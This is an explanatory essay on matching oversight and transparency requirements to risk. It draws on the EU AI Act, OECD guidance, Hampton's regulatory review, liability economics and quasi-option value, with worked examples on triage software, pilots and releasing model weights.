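# Matching oversight and transparency requirements to risk

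## What risk, oversight and transparency mean

Governments, hospitals and companies usually require more review and disclosure where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and little paperwork for much else. This practice follows the principle of proportionality, which is that the burden of a requirement should match the risk it addresses. Regulators have long applied this principle to medicines. Since 2024 it has also shaped the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission describes in *AI Act* as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI worldwide.

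Risk depends on how serious a system's mistakes are, as well as how often it makes them. Suppose a music recommender and a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency (triage) each make a bad choice 2 times in 100. A streaming service that plays 100 million recommended songs a day then plays 2 million that listeners didn't want, while an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day puts 4 of them in the wrong place in the queue. The recommender makes half a million times as many mistakes, but hardly anyone would want it inspected, because listeners can skip a song they don't like. One of the four patients may have sepsis, and an hour's delay in treating her can't be undone.

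Officials sort such tools in much the same way. *Risk levels*, a short guide to the AI Act from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists personalised product suggestions, spam filters and computer games among the applications that carry no particular risk and face minimal rules or none. Emergency triage sits near the other end. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's account of draft guidance from the Commission, reports that a tool that prioritises emergency patients counts as "high-risk" even if it makes no clinical assessment. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but only under the Act's strictest duties. Neither classification depends on how often the software errs.

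### The parts of a risk

The legal definition is short. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. "Combined" leaves the arithmetic open. The obvious reading is multiplication:

expected harm = likelihood of harm × severity for each person × number of people affected

Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm, not the error rate. Most of the recommender's errors and some of the triage tool's errors hurt no one. For example, the triage tool may move a patient with a sprained wrist up three places without consequence.

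The formula is useful, but it can give very different risks the same score. A 1-in-10 chance of injuring 10 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring 10,000 people both come to one expected injury, yet few health ministers would treat them as the same problem. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body) avoids the multiplication and divides severity into three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, as with software that determines the length of criminal sentences. Scope is how many people the harm reaches, as when biased recommendations lead a welfare office to cancel aid for thousands of families. "Irremediable character" is the limits on restoring people to where they stood before, as when a chatbot recommends self-harm to a user and the resulting harm can't be put right. Likelihood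 is a separate factor. The OECD doesn't give companies a formula for weighing an unlikely disaster against a frequent nuisance. A company that faces both has to show that it monitors both and can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

Scale and scope together make up the stakes of a decision. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo a harm or a decision, how completely, at what cost and how soon. The OECD treats it as part of severity, but it deserves its own name because people who can take back a decision remain free to choose again once they know more (economists call this option value). European lawmakers consider reversibility only in some places. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a "serious incident" only if it is irreversible as well as serious, while serious harm to property or the environment counts even if it is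 reversible.

### The risk of a domain and the risk of a system

A domain is a field of use, such as triage, lending or music recommendation. Emergency medicine is a high-stakes domain, but a program used in an emergency department is not necessarily dangerous. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft leaves appointment tools, patient identification systems and software that transcribes emergency calls outside the triage category. The last exclusion is debatable, because a wrong street name in a transcript can also delay an ambulance. Domain risk is a first guess about what tends to go wrong in a field, while system risk depends on what a particular program does there and what happens to people when it does it badly.

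The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exempt a program from the high-risk category if it only turns a human recruiter's list of tasks, qualifications and skills into a job description, because the Commission considers that it hardly influences who gets hired. The guidelines class the same type of program as high-risk if it chooses the required qualifications itself from a rough outline of the post, or scores applicants' CVs against the description it wrote. The domain and employer are the same in both cases, but more of the outcome depends on the software in the second.

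The same draft shows that a legal category can track risk imperfectly. It classes software that watches students for signs of cheating during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism, because that involves no live monitoring during a test. This is a sensible reading of the Act's wording, but a student whom the plagiarism checker wrongly flags may still lose a degree. The draft is not binding, and the Commission took comments on it until 23 July 2026. The duties apply to uses like these from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

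### Oversight and transparency

Oversight is the power to check what a system or an organisation does and to intervene when something is wrong. Both abilities are necessary, because overseers who can't intervene can't correct the problems they find, and they can only guess when to intervene if they can't see what the system is doing.

Intervention takes several forms. Since its revision in May 2024, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, has called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Two of the heavier measures in the AI Act are recall, which takes a system away from those who already have it or disables it, and withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. On a hospital ward, oversight can be as modest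 as a nurse moving a patient up the queue against the software's ranking. Osborne Clarke explain that a developer cannot take a tool out of the Act's high-risk category by adding a clinician's review, because the Act already requires such review for high-risk systems.

Transparency means giving information about a system or decision to people outside the group that controls it. In the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, this includes telling people that AI is in use and how developers build, train and operate the system. It generally does not include disclosing source code or proprietary datasets, partly because these may be trade secrets and partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

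People often ask for "transparency and oversight" in one breath, as if getting one brought the other. Two invented cases show otherwise.

In the first hospital, the board secretly appoints an inspector. She runs old cases through the triage tool, finds that it ranks elderly patients with chest pain too low, and orders the staff to switch it off that afternoon. The patients are safer, but they do not know it because she publishes nothing. This is oversight without transparency. It worked, but the public cannot tell whether an inspector is diligent or lazy. A state inspector bound to secrecy would be nearly the same case, except that one person outside the hospital would know.

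The second hospital has transparency without oversight. It discloses in an honest annual report that the tool ranks elderly patients with chest pain too low, but it keeps using the tool. The hospital has no inspector, and no regulator has authority over the tool. Patients cannot ask for a different ranking, and the law gives them no claim if they are injured.

The second case is the more common worry among scholars. In *AI and transparency*, Aula and Erkkilä (2024) point out that knowing about a harm may do little good if existing law doesn't protect against it. They add that disclosures often lack a critical audience, since most citizens have neither the knowledge nor the resources to challenge an algorithm's decisions. Selective disclosure can even leave people worse off by giving them a false sense of security. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a system whose owner discloses nothing.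 In an algorithmic audit, they analyse a system's outcomes for signs of bias or error, often without access to its inner workings. Such an audit covers the checking part of oversight, but someone else must supply the power to intervene.

### Explainability and accountability

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that transparency is about what a system did, while explainability is about how it made its decisions. A notice that software ranks the patients in a room is transparent, but it doesn't tell the woman in fourteenth place that her normal pulse and her age put her there. She may need to know that in order to object if the pulse reading was wrong.

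The OECD notes that requiring explainability may reduce the accuracy of some types of system, because developers may have to cut the number of variables to a set small enough for humans to follow. For a triage tool, that could mean a ranking that patients understand better but that is wrong more often. How much accuracy to give up depends on the system and on the significance of the outcome, and the OECD allows for both factors.

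Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for an outcome and bear consequences for it. Scholars disagree about how transparency relates to accountability. In Aula and Erkkilä's survey, some hold that transparency is itself a form of accountability, some that it is a preliminary step, and others that the relationship depends on which aspect of the system is made visible. The second hospital is evidence against the first position, because its report left out nothing important and still nobody had to answer for anything.

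Disclosure can also be meant to make people trust AI and use it. The OECD mentions greater "acceptance and trust" among the purposes of transparency. Aula and Erkkilä see a tension here, since a rule designed to encourage use may differ from one designed to catch failures. They cite an experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) in which explanations increased citizens' trust in algorithmic decisions more than access to the algorithm did. The finding does not show whether that trust was deserved, which only someone with the power to check can establish.

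### Four questions about any disclosure rule

"More transparency" is too vague to be a proposal. A rule becomes definite once it answers four questions.

- Who receives the information? The NTIA describes gaps along the whole chain from developers to the organisations that deploy a system and on to the people it affects. An employer may need to know whether the training data resemble its own applicants. The gap runs the other way too: the developer of an image generator needs reports of later adaptations and incidents if it is to do anything about deepfakes.
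- How deep does it go? At the shallow end is the bare fact that AI is in use. Further down come the data sources, the test results and known limitations, and at the bottom the complete code. The OECD advises companies to tailor disclosures to their audiences and names several formats of different depth, from "AI nutrition labels" to full technical reports.
- When does it arrive? A patient can use a warning before treatment and a hospital can use one before purchase. After an injury the same document is mainly of interest to lawyers. Information also goes stale, and because developers keep updating their systems, the NTIA wants them to keep updating what they publish as well.
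- Can anyone verify it? The NTIA distinguishes information that companies "push" out, such as a report, from information that others "pull" from the system through access of their own. A reader of a pushed report has to take its author's word. Verification also needs records. The OECD calls this traceability, and its list of what a company could document includes the code, the parameters and the computing requirements that someone would need to reproduce the system's outputs.

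A waiting-room sign about medical software and a technical file sent to the regulator are both forms of transparency, but neither can replace the other. The sign reaches everyone and contains almost no information. Patients see it in time to ask for a nurse, but it gives them no way to check the software. Only a few officials receive the technical file, which may run to thousands of pages and can arrive months before the first patient does. If they can also test the software, they can check whether the file is accurate.

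### Two statements of proportionality

In the rationale accompanying the principle, the OECD writes that "Disclosure should be made with proportion to the importance of the interaction." The text that governments adopted in the OECD's Recommendation is looser and calls for meaningful information "appropriate to the context". The rationale does not define importance, which can differ from risk. A conversation with a chatbot about a bereavement may matter enormously to the person having it but carry little risk, while an automated check on a water valve could harm a town without interacting with anybody.

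The NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels*, published in March 2024 after a public consultation, reported a "baseline plus" approach suggested by one commenter, Guardian Assembly. All models and applications in every sector would meet some baseline standard of assurance, and those with higher risk would carry additional obligations. The NTIA itself concluded that a tiered approach has the benefit of keeping obligations proportionate to a system's risks and capabilities. The document records American thinking at the time and is not a guide to current US rules, although the OECD still listed the wider NTIA report among its sources in 2026.

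"Baseline plus" differs from the European scheme in how it treats the lowest-risk systems. Guardian Assembly's minimum requirements would apply to the music recommender, while the Bundesnetzagentur's description of the AI Act says such applications may face no rules at all. Both schemes are proportionate, because proportionality requires only that the triage tool carry a heavier burden than the recommender. It does not determine how heavy that burden should be or whether the lightest burden may be zero.

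It is also not entirely clear what the burden should be proportionate to. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a scholarly article on the Act's logic, proposes matching transparency and human oversight to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity, so a poorly understood tool might face more scrutiny than a familiar one. In its advice to companies, the OECD also considers the size and resources of the enterprise. That is reasonable as advice about effort, since a small firm cannot run a large firm's compliance department. But if a five-person firm builds a triage tool that ranks a patient too low, the patient can be harmed as badly as by a large firm's tool.

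## The argument for matching requirements to stakes

The case for proportionality rests on four premises:

1. Oversight is costly.
2. The benefit of oversight rises with the harm it prevents.
3. The capacity for oversight is limited.
4. People can rank risks well enough in advance.

Therefore, requirements should rise with risk. The premises are all plausible, but some are weaker than others, and some support a slightly different conclusion.

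### A worked example

Suppose that two systems each make 100,000 decisions a year and get 1% of them wrong, which comes to 1,000 errors. A review costs £200,000 and catches half of the errors. What the review saves in a year is

saving = decisions × error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error

Suppose that reviewing either of two systems would cost £200,000 and prevent 500 errors. If the first system picks songs and each error does £0.01 of harm, the review prevents £5 of harm. If the second system decides on loans and each error costs somebody £2,000, the same review prevents £1 million of harm. The review breaks even when each error does £400 of harm.

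Now let the song system grow to 10 billion decisions a year while the review still costs £200,000. The review catches 50 million errors, so even if each does only a penny's harm, it saves £500,000 and can be justified. This arithmetic may seem to justify too many reviews. The streaming service described earlier plays 2 million unwanted songs a day, and it would deserve a review if each one did a tenth of a penny's harm. One could fairly reply that having to skip a song is not a harm at all, but that is a judgement about what counts as harm, which can't come from the formula.

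The result also depends on the review cost being fixed, which is realistic if reviewers examine the software once and every copy behaves alike. If people have to check decisions one at a time, reviewing 10 billion decisions would cost £20 billion at the original review's £2 per decision. A regulator with only £200,000 should still review the loan system first, although both reviews would now pay for themselves.

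### Cost, and British "better regulation"

Oversight costs money, and the British government addressed the size of that cost in a long programme known as "better regulation". The Better Regulation Task Force, an advisory body set up in 1997, named proportionality and targeting among its five principles of good regulation. In 2004, the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the businessman Philip Hampton to find ways to reduce the burden of inspections and paperwork without lowering standards.

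In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) counted more than 3 million inspections a year by 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities. Regulators that visited more than 25,000 businesses a year budgeted about £1,000 per inspection, while some smaller ones budgeted £7,600. Hampton also cites a survey in which businesses with two employees spent over six hours per employee each month on regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50.

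Hampton's review covered only these administrative costs, which he distinguished from policy costs, such as the price of a pollution filter. Environmentalists and industrialists may disagree about the filter, but he thought both should want the monitoring to cost no more than a proper risk assessment requires. The Independent, reporting on his interim findings, gave figures for the total ranging from £7 billion to £30 billion "or even higher". The first premise requires only that the cost be substantial, so it holds for any of these figures, but setting the right level of burden requires a more accurate estimate.

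Hampton recommended that every regulator base its enforcement on risk assessment and that no inspection take place without a reason. He expected this to cut inspections by up to a third, or about a million a year, and wanted regulators to spend the savings on advice to businesses. The government accepted all 35 recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*, and a 2006 Act required regulators to have regard to principles of good regulation.

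The programme aimed to make inspections both better directed and fewer, but only the first aim follows from the argument for proportionality. In one of Hampton's own examples, local inspectors made 370,000 checks on alcohol measures in 2002–03 and found 2% of them inaccurate. They made only 18,600 checks on traders' weights, of which 6% were inaccurate. Hampton calculated that doubling the share of weights they checked, and cutting the share of alcohol measures from 22% to 5%, would have saved a quarter of a million inspections. The remaining inspections would have found faults more often, but at the same error rates they would have found about 3,900 in total instead of about 8,500. Hampton could accept that because most alcohol measures are designed to fail in the customer's favour, so the missed faults would do little harm. That is a good reason for the cut, but better targeting alone would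 not have justified it.

### Risk and preventable harm

The second premise is close to a truism, since preventing more harm is better than preventing less. But the conclusion is about risk, and an inspector may not be able to do much good in a very dangerous workplace.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined this gap using inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had chosen some workplaces at random. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and that it would have done nearly as well by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. So risk was a good stand-in for preventable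 harm, at least for injuries that are common enough to count.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) cites research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference to how fast compliance decays. If that were true in general, it would be a reason to inspect less everywhere, including at dangerous sites.

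### Limited capacity

OSHA has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on an economics blog. An agency that can visit so few workplaces can only decide which ones to visit.

If a regulator doesn't deliberately decide where to inspect, its staff will decide for it. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Julia Black recalls a legal services regulator that reviewed its inspection patterns and found that its staff spent most of the summer months inspecting firms by the seaside.

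Black distinguishes risk-based operation, in which a regulator deploys its staff according to risk, from risk-based design, in which the rules themselves vary in reach and strictness. A shortage of inspectors is a strong reason for risk-based operation but a weaker one for risk-based design, because firms do most of the work of compliance. A legislature could require every software developer to keep test records without hiring officials to read them. The case for lighter rules where risk is low therefore has to rest mainly on what the rules cost firms.

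Uniform rules also have advantages. Black's example is a speed limit that stays the same in all road conditions. Such a rule is clear and costs little to write or enforce, although it catches some harmless conduct and misses some dangerous conduct. A regulator should sort activities by risk only where the gain from better targeting outweighs the time and money that sorting takes.

### Ranking in advance

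The fourth premise does not require precise estimates. In the worked example, the harms per error differ by a factor of 200,000, so an analyst could misjudge both by a factor of ten and still rank the systems correctly. The decision to review is more sensitive to such mistakes. If a loan error actually costs £200 rather than £2,000, the review saves £100,000 but costs £200,000.

A regulator can also have a usable ranking and ignore it. In 2002–03, British trading standards officers made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises, which covered only 60% of them, and more than 71,000 inspections of low-risk premises. Hampton also mentions a pet cemetery that the Environment Agency inspected eight times a year under its rules for waste sites. After the agency began to assess waste sites by risk, its annual inspections fell from 125,000 to 84,000. This clearly saved work, but we can't tell from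 the number of inspections whether pollution stayed the same.

Past harm can be a poor guide to danger. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while missing firms that report injuries inaccurately and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused grave harm. Hampton's partial remedy was to keep a small share of inspections random. Random visits test whether the ranking is accurate and give low-ranked firms some reason to comply. OSHA's random inspections also gave Johnson and colleagues a fair comparison.

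Better data will not settle every dispute about how to rank risks. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that identifying and ranking risks involves "inescapably normative and political choices". A regulator and the residents of a housing estate may well disagree about how a bad smell over the estate compares with a polluted river. Agencies' own interests can also affect the ranking. In their earlier article, Black and Baldwin describe divisions that exaggerate their risks to win resources, and regulators that tend to label only as many risks "high" as they have the resources to manage. Where firms in higher categories pay higher fees, an agency short of money may be tempted to move firms up.

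### Low risks that add up

Black and Baldwin worked with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Their main concern is the sites ranked lowest for risk, which make up most of those regulated. In practice, they write, "low risk" means "low priority". Resources are finite, so every hour an agency moves to a high-risk site is taken from other work, and they think Hampton and other advocates of the policy underplay this.

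Thousands of farms may each let a little effluent into the same river when they clean their milking parlours. An inspector who scores one farm at a time will rate each as low risk, even though together they are badly polluting the river. An agency that scored the activity as a whole instead of each site would find a large risk.

The worked example has the same structure. Suppose that 100,000 companies each use the song software for 100,000 decisions a year. Reviewing any one company costs £200,000 and saves £5, so a regulator that considers each company separately will never review any of them. Together the companies make 10 billion decisions a year, and a single review of their shared software saves £500,000.

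Low risks can also change. A site may start to use different chemicals, or waste may pile up where it used to move through quickly. Black and Baldwin are especially wary of sites that are low-risk only because somebody manages them well, since managers leave or grow complacent. They want regulators to distinguish these sites from ones that couldn't do intolerable harm even if badly managed, and stable risks from those likely to change or accumulate.

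Changes in risk are hard to detect. Officials in the four agencies told the researchers that they noticed such changes mainly through inspections and regular reports, and that the government drive to reduce burdens was hindering them. A regulator that stops visiting low-risk sites therefore loses much of its ability to learn when they are no longer low-risk. Some agencies had found cheaper substitutes. Ireland's relied heavily on operators' self-assessments, and the agency for England and Wales used third-party audits of farms. These difficulties are not a case against ranking.

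### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

The worked example compares a review with doing nothing. Most legal systems have another option, which is to let people act and make them pay for the harm they cause.

The economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out how this can work without any inspector. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

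x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the firm pays h whenever it causes an accident. It then faces exactly this sum, so it chooses the right amount of care out of self-interest. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. That can produce the same level of care, but a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does. This weakness matters for software that makes billions of decisions.

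In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms often understand their own technology better than officials do, which favours liability. Liability cases cost a dollar or more in administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, but the system costs nothing until someone is hurt.

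High stakes strengthen the case for requirements mainly because a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Take a firm with £1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. A safeguard costing £200,000 a year would halve that chance, sparing society £500,000 a year in expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than its £1 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected annual loss only from £10,000 to £5,000. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the firm no financial reason to buy the safeguard, but a rule could require it to.

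Liability also fails for very small harms, because nobody sues over a penny. The song system with 10 billion decisions could do £1 million of harm a year without anyone bringing a claim. Liability therefore works best for harms that are easy to trace, big enough to be worth a lawsuit, and small enough for the injurer to pay. Damages also do little for a loss that money can't restore.

Shavell thought the existing division between liability and regulation was broadly sensible, with courts mainly handling ordinary accidents and regulators handling serious hazards to health or the environment. Shavell (1984) adds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both together is generally better, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. His analysis also bears on the OECD's advice to consider a company's size. A five-person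 firm with a dangerous product is less likely than a large one to be able to pay for the harm it does, which is a reason to check it more closely beforehand.

### Rights and cost

The argument so far has put a price on harm, and some people will object to doing that at all. Suppose a benefits office uses software for 100,000 decisions a year and wrongly refuses 1,000 people, who lose an average of £300 each. The £200,000 review would prevent 500 of those refusals and save £150,000. By the cost argument, the office should skip the review because it costs £50,000 more than it saves. But if these people have a right to the benefit and to a fair decision about it, that £50,000 doesn't excuse the office for treating them unfairly. The calculation also leaves out who the 500 people are, so the total would still be £150,000 if most of them were disabled.

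The usual way to accommodate the objection is to guarantee certain rights at every risk level. Anyone the software refuses would be entitled to know that software was involved, to get a reason, and to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The office would owe them this without anyone having to show that the benefits exceed the cost. The risk level would then determine any additional requirements, such as the £200,000 review. The "baseline plus" scheme that Guardian Assembly proposed to the NTIA has this structure, although its baseline consists of assurance standards rather than individual rights.

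I think the reply answers the claim that proportionality must let rights be traded away, but safeguards still cost money. Appeals need staff, and if the floor includes every safeguard that anyone considers a right, the same requirements apply to everybody and the risk levels make no difference. Enforcement also remains selective, because an agency that can visit 1% of benefits offices must choose where to check that refusal letters give reasons. The other 99% still owe their applicants those reasons, and an applicant who doesn't get them can complain without waiting for an inspector.

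## Why reversibility matters separately from severity

A benefits office that wrongly refuses someone £300 can pay the money later, but a hospital that treats sepsis an hour late can't undo any harm the delay caused. The OECD counts reversibility as part of severity. Reversibility matters separately because it also affects when to act and how much to find out first, while severity is only a reason to prevent a harm.

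Some irreversible losses are trivial. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back and which nobody thinks deserves special precautions. Some serious harms are reversible, such as a badly broken leg that heals. How long a harm lasts is also separate from whether it can be reversed. A false entry on a credit file may keep a family from getting a mortgage for six years, even though a clerk could have deleted it at any time. If a prison wrongly refuses a man leave for his father's funeral, he loses one afternoon, but the loss can't be reversed.

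Reversibility also comes in degrees. In the talk *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares reversing an action to cleaning up spilled flour. Most of the flour is easy to clean up, but the last particle is almost impossible to find. The chance of a complete reversal is therefore a poor measure of reversibility, and it may be sensible to stop before the reversal is complete and put the effort elsewhere.

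### Technical, financial and social reversibility

A change is technically reversible if a known procedure can restore the earlier state. For example, an engineer can undo a software update by reinstalling the previous version, but biologists cannot yet bring back a species from nothing.

Financial reversibility depends on how much of the money already spent can be recovered. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most business investment is largely irreversible in this sense. A firm can't recover any of what it spends on advertising, and it can resell office computers only for much less than they cost. It can, however, close a bank account and lose almost nothing.

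Whether a social change is reversible depends on who has to reverse it. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines irreversibility relative to a particular party. The effects must be likely to last for that party's lifetime, the party must have no means of undoing them and no way to acquire any, and the change must destroy something the party has reason to think is irreplaceable. A change can also qualify by creating something, such as nuclear waste. Tanzania has granted foreign investors 99-year leases on land. The government may be able to treat such a lease as temporary, but the smallholders who farmed the land will be dead before it expires. When the last speaker of a language dies, by contrast, the loss is irreversible for everyone.

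A hospital can switch off its triage software in a minute, but the decision to adopt it may be harder to reverse. The hospital may owe five more years of licence fees, and the nurses who knew how to rank patients without the software may have retired.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows why irreversibility changes the timing of a decision. In its example, an authority must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and it doesn't yet know how much future visitors will value the trees. The authority can still sell the timber later if it preserves the forest now, but it can't restore the virgin forest after logging it. It should therefore count the lost option to preserve the forest as one of the costs of logging.

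This kind of option value is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn something during the delay.

Suppose that a company can deploy a system for two years. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and yields 10 a year, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and causes a permanent loss of 100. Nobody can tell yet which it is. Ignoring interest,

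deploy now = 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 100 = 8

If a year of testing would reveal the truth, the company could wait and then deploy the system only if it is safe:

wait = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is slightly better, even though it gives up a year of benefits that would probably have come without any harm.

Now suppose that the company can switch off a harmful system after the first year, having lost only 10:

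deploy now, with a switch = 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 17

A smaller total loss doesn't necessarily mean that the system itself is less dangerous. If a harmful system does 10 of damage in its first year and 90 in its second, the total is 10 or 100 depending on whether somebody can stop it in between. The argument can hold even if stopping it causes further losses. If the total loss from a harmful system, including any loss from stopping it, is *c*, deploying now is worth 18 − 0.1*c*, which is more than 9 whenever *c* is below 90.

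Finally, suppose the harm is permanent again and testing teaches the company nothing. After waiting a year, it faces the same odds with only one year of benefits left, so deploying then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. It would do better never to deploy, so waiting is worth 0.

| | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, testing reveals the truth | 8 | 9 |
| Harm can be stopped at a loss of 10, testing reveals the truth | 17 | 9 |
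| Harm is permanent, only deployment reveals the truth | 8 | 0 |

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, clear up a common confusion about these numbers. An analyst who overlooked the information testing could provide would value waiting at 0 and recommend deployment. Quasi-option value corrects for this mistake. It is the value of waiting with the information minus the value without it, or 9 − 0 = 9. If the analyst subtracts it from the value of deploying now, as a notional tax, 8 becomes −1 and the recommendation changes. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the *net* advantage of waiting, which is only 1 in this example, can be. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting 9.5, so the company should deploy despite the irreversibility, which is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's argument.

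The example allows only all-or-nothing choices, and economists have asked how far the result extends. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the tendency to commit less when more information is coming holds more widely than most had recognised, but it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. People also seem to behave this way in practice. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that their subjects' choices strongly supported a version of the theory that the French economist Claude Henry had published in the same year as Arrow and Fisher.

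### Pilots and staged release

In the last row of the table, caution may not mean waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this situation dependent learning, because the information comes only from development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is oil worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common than they look, because the main uncertainty is often about environmental damage, which scientists can study without developing anything.

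Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the case for holding back can disappear when the only way to get information is to commit irreversibly.

A hospital considering triage software can learn a lot without putting patients at risk. It can run old cases through the tool, or let the tool rank today's patients in the background while the nurses follow their own ranking. But to learn whether tired nurses defer to the software, the hospital has to let them use its rankings to triage patients.

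A pilot limits how many people that involves. Suppose that the company deploys the system to a share *f* of its users in the first year, that the harm is proportional to the number of users, and that the pilot reveals the truth. Then

pilot = 0.9 × (10*f* + 10) − 0.1 × 100*f* = 9 − *f*

A pilot with 10% of users is worth 8.9, almost as much as waiting for a perfect test and clearly more than full deployment, which is worth 8. A very small pilot may reveal nothing, even though the smallest possible pilot seems best under the formula. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of harming anyone, and so of exposing the fault. Fisher and Hanemann point out more generally that the best scale depends on how quickly extra development stops yielding extra information.

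Pilots can also fail because the harm isn't proportional to their size. If the company releases a modified organism that breeds, one field may cause the whole loss of 100. The 10% pilot is then worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 100 = −0.1, which is worse than either full deployment or doing nothing. A small release is a safeguard only if its harm stays small and the developer waits long enough before the next stage for problems to appear.

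### Four test cases

The office that wrongly refused the benefit can reverse its decision and repay the £300 with interest, which fully reverses the loss if the money arrives within a week. If it arrives eight months later, the applicant may have lost her flat, and the repayment won't get it back. She can't reverse the refusal herself, so whether the harm is reversible depends partly on how quickly the office handles her appeal. An office that lets appeals pile up makes its errors more permanent, even if its error rate stays the same.

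Suppose the police arrest a man because face-recognition software matched him to the wrong photograph, and let him go after 30 hours. The police reversed their decision, but he can't get the 30 hours back, and his employer and children may have seen him in handcuffs. A court can award damages, but they would compensate him without replacing what he lost. Pols and Romijn borrow an example in which a loaf of bread may compensate a person for losing a glass of water, although it is no substitute for water. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if any available remedy "is not enough", and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. A policy of releasing people quickly limits the damage, but it can't replace a check before the arrest.

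A heritable genome edit is a change to an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit. Once a child is born with it, doctors have no practical way to remove it from all her cells. She could avoid passing it on by not having children or by selecting embryos, but these are heavy burdens that she didn't choose. Some effects might appear only in middle age, when she may already have children. The edit isn't necessarily harmful, and its permanence is a benefit if it removes a fatal disease from a family. But a mistake would be very hard to contain, even in a small trial, because the trial would not limit how many descendants each participant has.

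The last case is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and needed to run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model in an afternoon. After publication, it can't find and delete everyone else's copies. The release is therefore irreversible, even if the model turns out to be harmless or the harm is short-lived, as when the model helps people exploit a software flaw that engineers soon repair. A staged release works well for access through the developer's servers, but much less well for the weights, because any one of a hundred trusted testers could leak the file.

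It would be hard to give any of these cases a single reversibility score, even if an official scheme requires one. The score depends on whether we mean the decision or its effects, who has to undo them, and how long they have waited to do so.

### Is everything irreversible?

Sunstein thinks "irreversible" means very little until somebody defines it. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a government postpones an oil project for five years, it loses the oil it would have had in those years. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) extends the point to public health and medicine, where delay can do much more harm. A patient may die while regulators wait for better evidence about a drug.

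Precautions can also have irreversible effects. Cutting emissions early seems wise because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but the money spent on cuts cannot be recovered, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other hazards that it may be unable to undo. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility together favour less investment in cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees about the climate, but only after comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

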